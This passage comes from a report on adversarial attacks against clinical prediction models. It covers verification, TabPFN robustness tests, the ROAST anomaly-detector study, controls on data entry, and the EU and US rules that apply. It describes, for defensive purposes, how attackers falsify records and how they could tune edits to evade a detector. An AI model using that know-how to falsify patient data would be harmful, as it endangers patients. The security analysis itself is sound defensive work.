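Formal verification can sometimes prove that a model is safe, which a failed attack never does. *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks* (Scholten, 2026) calls the property to be proved "local robustness", meaning that no valid adversarial example exists within the budget around a given record.

A verifier writes the model and the budget as equations and inequalities, and a solver then checks whether any permitted record gets a different prediction. If the solver shows that none does, this proves that the prediction cannot change for that patient within that budget. The developer can also add plausibility rules as inequalities, which is easy for linear rules like the 30 for WiDS.

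Proving that a linear score is robust takes one line of arithmetic. Many neural networks consist of units that output either zero or their own input, and a solver may have to consider both cases for each unit. Fifty such units allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, although a good solver rules out most of them early. A solver can also handle boosted trees, since each tree has a limited number of possible outputs. A proof would be especially useful for trees, because some common attacks fail on them for reasons unrelated to robustness.

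Scholten considers verification infeasible for large models, so the thesis uses attacks on TabPFN version 2 instead. For each record, it runs a binary search for the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds. This gives only an upper limit on the true minimum.

On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, TabPFN looked much more robust than two simpler classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine. But when Scholten altered records to fool the simpler models and then tested TabPFN on those records, it misclassified nearly all of them. TabPFN was vulnerable to adversarial examples, but its own gradients were unreliable for finding them. The same thing happened on a spam dataset, while results on other data were mixed.

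This is a reason to be careful with the AICL figures, because Djilani and colleagues report only direct attacks on their hardened models. CAA reduces the problem by including a search that doesn't use gradients, but records altered to fool simpler models could still cause the hardened models to miss more deaths.

### Screening records with an anomaly detector

An anomaly detector checks each record before the prediction model receives it and flags any that look unlike the training data. The developer can add one without changing the prediction model. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tried to improve such detectors by choosing which patients to train them on.

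The study used three kinds of prediction model: one for blood glucose in 12 people with type 1 diabetes, one for death in hospital using MIMIC data, and one for sepsis in intensive care. A falsely high glucose reading could lead the system to recommend insulin that the patient doesn't need.

ROAST first simulates an attack on every patient and scores its impact at each time t:

R(t) = S · (altered value − original value)²

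S is a fixed weight for the altered measurement. The method then sorts patients into two clusters by how their scores change over time, and labels the cluster with the lower typical score "less vulnerable". It trains the detector only on patients in that cluster, using both their real records and attacked copies. The cluster contained three of the 12 glucose patients, 889 of 13,000 in MIMIC, and 11,299 of 40,336 in the sepsis data.

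The label is questionable. Each experiment altered only one measurement, so S is the same for every patient and the score reflects only how far the attack moved the readings. A patient whose prediction changes after a tiny edit would count as less vulnerable, although security researchers would normally call that patient more vulnerable. However, in the glucose data, the label agreed with the attack's success rate for at least two of the three selected patients.

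ROAST raised recall (the share of attacked records that a detector catches) by a relative average of 16.2% under a black-box attack and 3.93% under the fast gradient sign method, compared with detectors trained on genuine records from all patients. The black-box average covers nine combinations of dataset and detector. Recall rose by 89.8% for one of them, a one-class support vector machine on MIMIC, and without it the average gain would be about 7%.

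That largest gain also came from attacks that a much simpler check could have caught. Elnawawy and colleagues restricted the altered pacemaker rates in MIMIC to between 150 and 200 beats per minute, while the highest rate in the real data was 130. Rejecting every rate above 130 would have caught every attack without flagging any genuine record in the dataset. The detector trained on all patients must have missed at least 47% of the attacks.

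Selective training cut the time to train a detector by 88.3% on average, not counting the attack simulation and clustering. At the published times per patient, those two steps would take about 11 hours for MIMIC, and selective training would save about five hours each time the developer retrained the support vector machine.

### False alarms and unusual patients

Precision, the share of flagged records that are really attacks, fell in only one of the nine black-box combinations, a nearest-neighbour detector on the glucose data, where it dropped by 5%. Under the fast gradient sign method, precision fell from 0.60 to 0.39 for the same kind of detector. It stayed at 0.54 for the support vector machine and at 0.9996 for MAD-GAN, which uses a generative network.

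These figures would be much lower in a hospital, where attacks are rare. If half of the test records were attacks and only one record in 1,000 is an attack in practice, a precision p becomes p′, where

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] · (1 / 999)

About 71% of MAD-GAN's flags would still be real attacks, whereas staff using the support vector machine would investigate about 850 genuine records for every attack they found. The high number of false alarms is partly due to a setting that treats half of the training records as attacks. A detector trained with this setting on genuine records alone flags about half of them.

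A detector probably flags unusual but genuine patients most. According to Elnawawy and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour detector lost precision on the glucose data because its training data included no patients like those left out, so it flagged more of their real readings. The patients left out also tended to have more readings outside the normal range, so the people who most need a working glucose model may get the most false alarms.

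Elnawawy and colleagues compared recall between the two clusters to check whether selective training was fair. Average recall for the "more vulnerable" patients rose from 0.65 to 0.71, almost the same as for the others. The detector therefore still catches attacks on those patients, but recall does not measure how often it wrongly flags them. A hospital should measure the false-alarm rate separately for patients with rare diseases, extreme results and long stays before it lets a detector block a record. The hospital could also let the alert through and ask staff to confirm the suspicious value.

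### When the attacker knows about the detector

None of the attacks on ROAST tried to avoid detection. An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the search by looking for a record x′ that maximises

J(θ, x′, y) − λ · A(x′)

A(x′) is the detector's anomaly score and λ is the weight the attacker gives to staying hidden. Elnawawy and colleagues expect such an attack to lower recall, particularly against neural-network detectors, which provide gradients. Even without this adaptation, ROAST lost its advantage under projected gradient descent. Its average recall was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for detectors trained on genuine and attacked records from all patients.

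Simonetto and colleagues go further, writing that every defence except adversarial training fails once the attacker knows about it and adapts. This claim is too strong for hospitals, because the research they cite comes from outside health care. A detector can still force an attacker to make smaller edits or give up on some patients, but it can do little about an edit as small as the blood pressure change in the worked example.

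### Controls outside the model

Controls on data entry and access make a false record harder to create or easier to trace. Each control works against some attackers but not others.

| Measure | Attackers it hinders | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Range and consistency checks | Anyone who enters impossible or contradictory values | A believable false value |
| Data provenance | Outsiders who alter results in transit or add training records | False values from an authorised source |
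| Audit logs that somebody reviews | Clinicians, coders and other staff with accounts | Patients who lie, and vendors or intruders who can edit the log |
| Query limits | Anyone who searches by repeatedly testing the live model | Attacks prepared on a surrogate or by hand |
| Less weight on easily falsified inputs | Patients, and clinicians who type those inputs | Vendors and intruders who can alter any field |

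Range and consistency checks are the cheapest defence. A check could have blocked the entry specifying a 300-pound toddler in the Houston transplant case, and requiring a matching treatment record for each dialysis entry would have made the German liver fraud harder. Staff need a way to override checks, because almost any rule will reject accurate data from some real patients. The hospital can log each override and review it later.

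Data provenance is a record of where each value came from and who has changed it. If a laboratory machine signs its results cryptographically and the prediction model's software verifies the signature, an intruder can't alter a potassium value in transit, as the UC San Diego team did, without being detected. The record also helps against poisoning, because a hospital can trace suspicious training rows to one account or site and remove them. The record doesn't show whether a value was correct when someone entered it.

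An audit log works mostly through deterrence. If a nurse changed a blood pressure reading three times and stopped when the alert turned off, the log would record it, and that pattern is easy to search for. But doctors and nurses also correct real mistakes, so a reviewer would have to compare the final value with the monitor or ask the patient. The people the log covers, including the vendor, must not be able to alter it.

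Query limits work against searches that need thousands of attempts. In Simonetto and colleagues' benchmark, the genetic search generates 100 records in each of 100 generations, or about 10,000 queries per patient. A limit of 20 score calculations per patient per day would stop that search and rarely affect ordinary care. It wouldn't stop the seven-query search on the patient in the worked example, or surrogate attacks, which need only one query at the end.

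A developer can also make the model depend less on inputs that are easy to falsify. Kireev and colleagues do this through adversarial training that limits the attacker by the cost of the edits instead of their distance from the original record. The search for adversarial examples then focuses on easy edits, such as denying smoking, and the model learns to rely less on the inputs they change. In tests on non-clinical data, they found that defences which treat every record as equally important can make a model less robust against attackers who gain more from some records than from others. Setting each record's budget according to the attacker's possible gain worked against these attackers and against those who gain equally from every record.

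For some inputs, getting the data from a more reliable source is better than reducing the input's weight in the model. Smoking affects a patient's risk, so a model that ignores it performs worse for honest patients. An insurer could ask for a test for recent smoking, and a clinic could weigh patients instead of asking them. For a ward alert, the monitor could send blood pressure directly to the record, which would also prevent nurses from mistyping it.

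### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance.

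The article requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the attacks in this report, which it lists as data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make the model err. Other articles support the outside controls. Article 10 covers the origin of training data, and Article 12 requires automatic event logs.

It is unclear whether "unauthorised third parties" includes staff and patients. The German transplant doctors had permission to enter data, and a patient who lies on a questionnaire is using it as intended. The clause on inputs designed to cause mistakes is not itself limited to unauthorised third parties, but it appears in the paragraph about them.

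A clinical prediction model is usually high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. Under EU device law, this includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act separately lists emergency triage, eligibility for public health care, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk uses. The mortality questionnaire from the survey section would therefore be high-risk if a life insurer used it to set premiums.

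As first adopted, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Developers can check the current consolidated text of the Act for the date that applies. Systems on the market before that date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

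Several kinds of model fall outside Article 15. Models built solely for scientific research are exempt. Software in the lowest device class is also excluded because it needs no outside assessment, and the same may be true of models that a hospital builds and uses only internally. Systems that screen insurance claims for fraud are not clearly on the list of high-risk uses, although attackers have one of the strongest financial motives to target them. A fixed formula such as MELD may not count as an AI system, so the best-documented case of manipulation could fall outside the Act.

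### What US rules require

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet, and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. Manufacturers must submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, provide updates, and list each device's software components.

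The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to meet these duties in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, whose 2025 version recommends threat modelling, a description of the security architecture, and penetration testing. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats to AI devices and asks manufacturers to describe their protections. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers the way the statute does.

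US law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a device if it is for health professionals, does not analyse medical images or signals, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. A simple risk score that shows its inputs and weights may qualify. That review offers little protection against falsified data, such as a false creatinine value, because the doctor would be checking the score against the same data. Billing and claims software is also outside the device rules, and a model that a hospital builds for its own wards is usually not submitted to the FDA. Whether or not a model is a device, the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to keep and examine activity logs for electronic health information.

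Neither Article 15 nor these FDA documents specifies a robustness test for tabular models, including a perturbation budget, a list of editable fields, plausibility rules or a minimum robust accuracy. A manufacturer could therefore report that a boosted-tree model withstood an attack that barely works on trees, and a reviewer would need to know the research to object. The AI Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and European standards bodies are drafting technical standards for robustness and cybersecurity. Those standards could require a test based on a specified attacker and the fields that attacker can edit.
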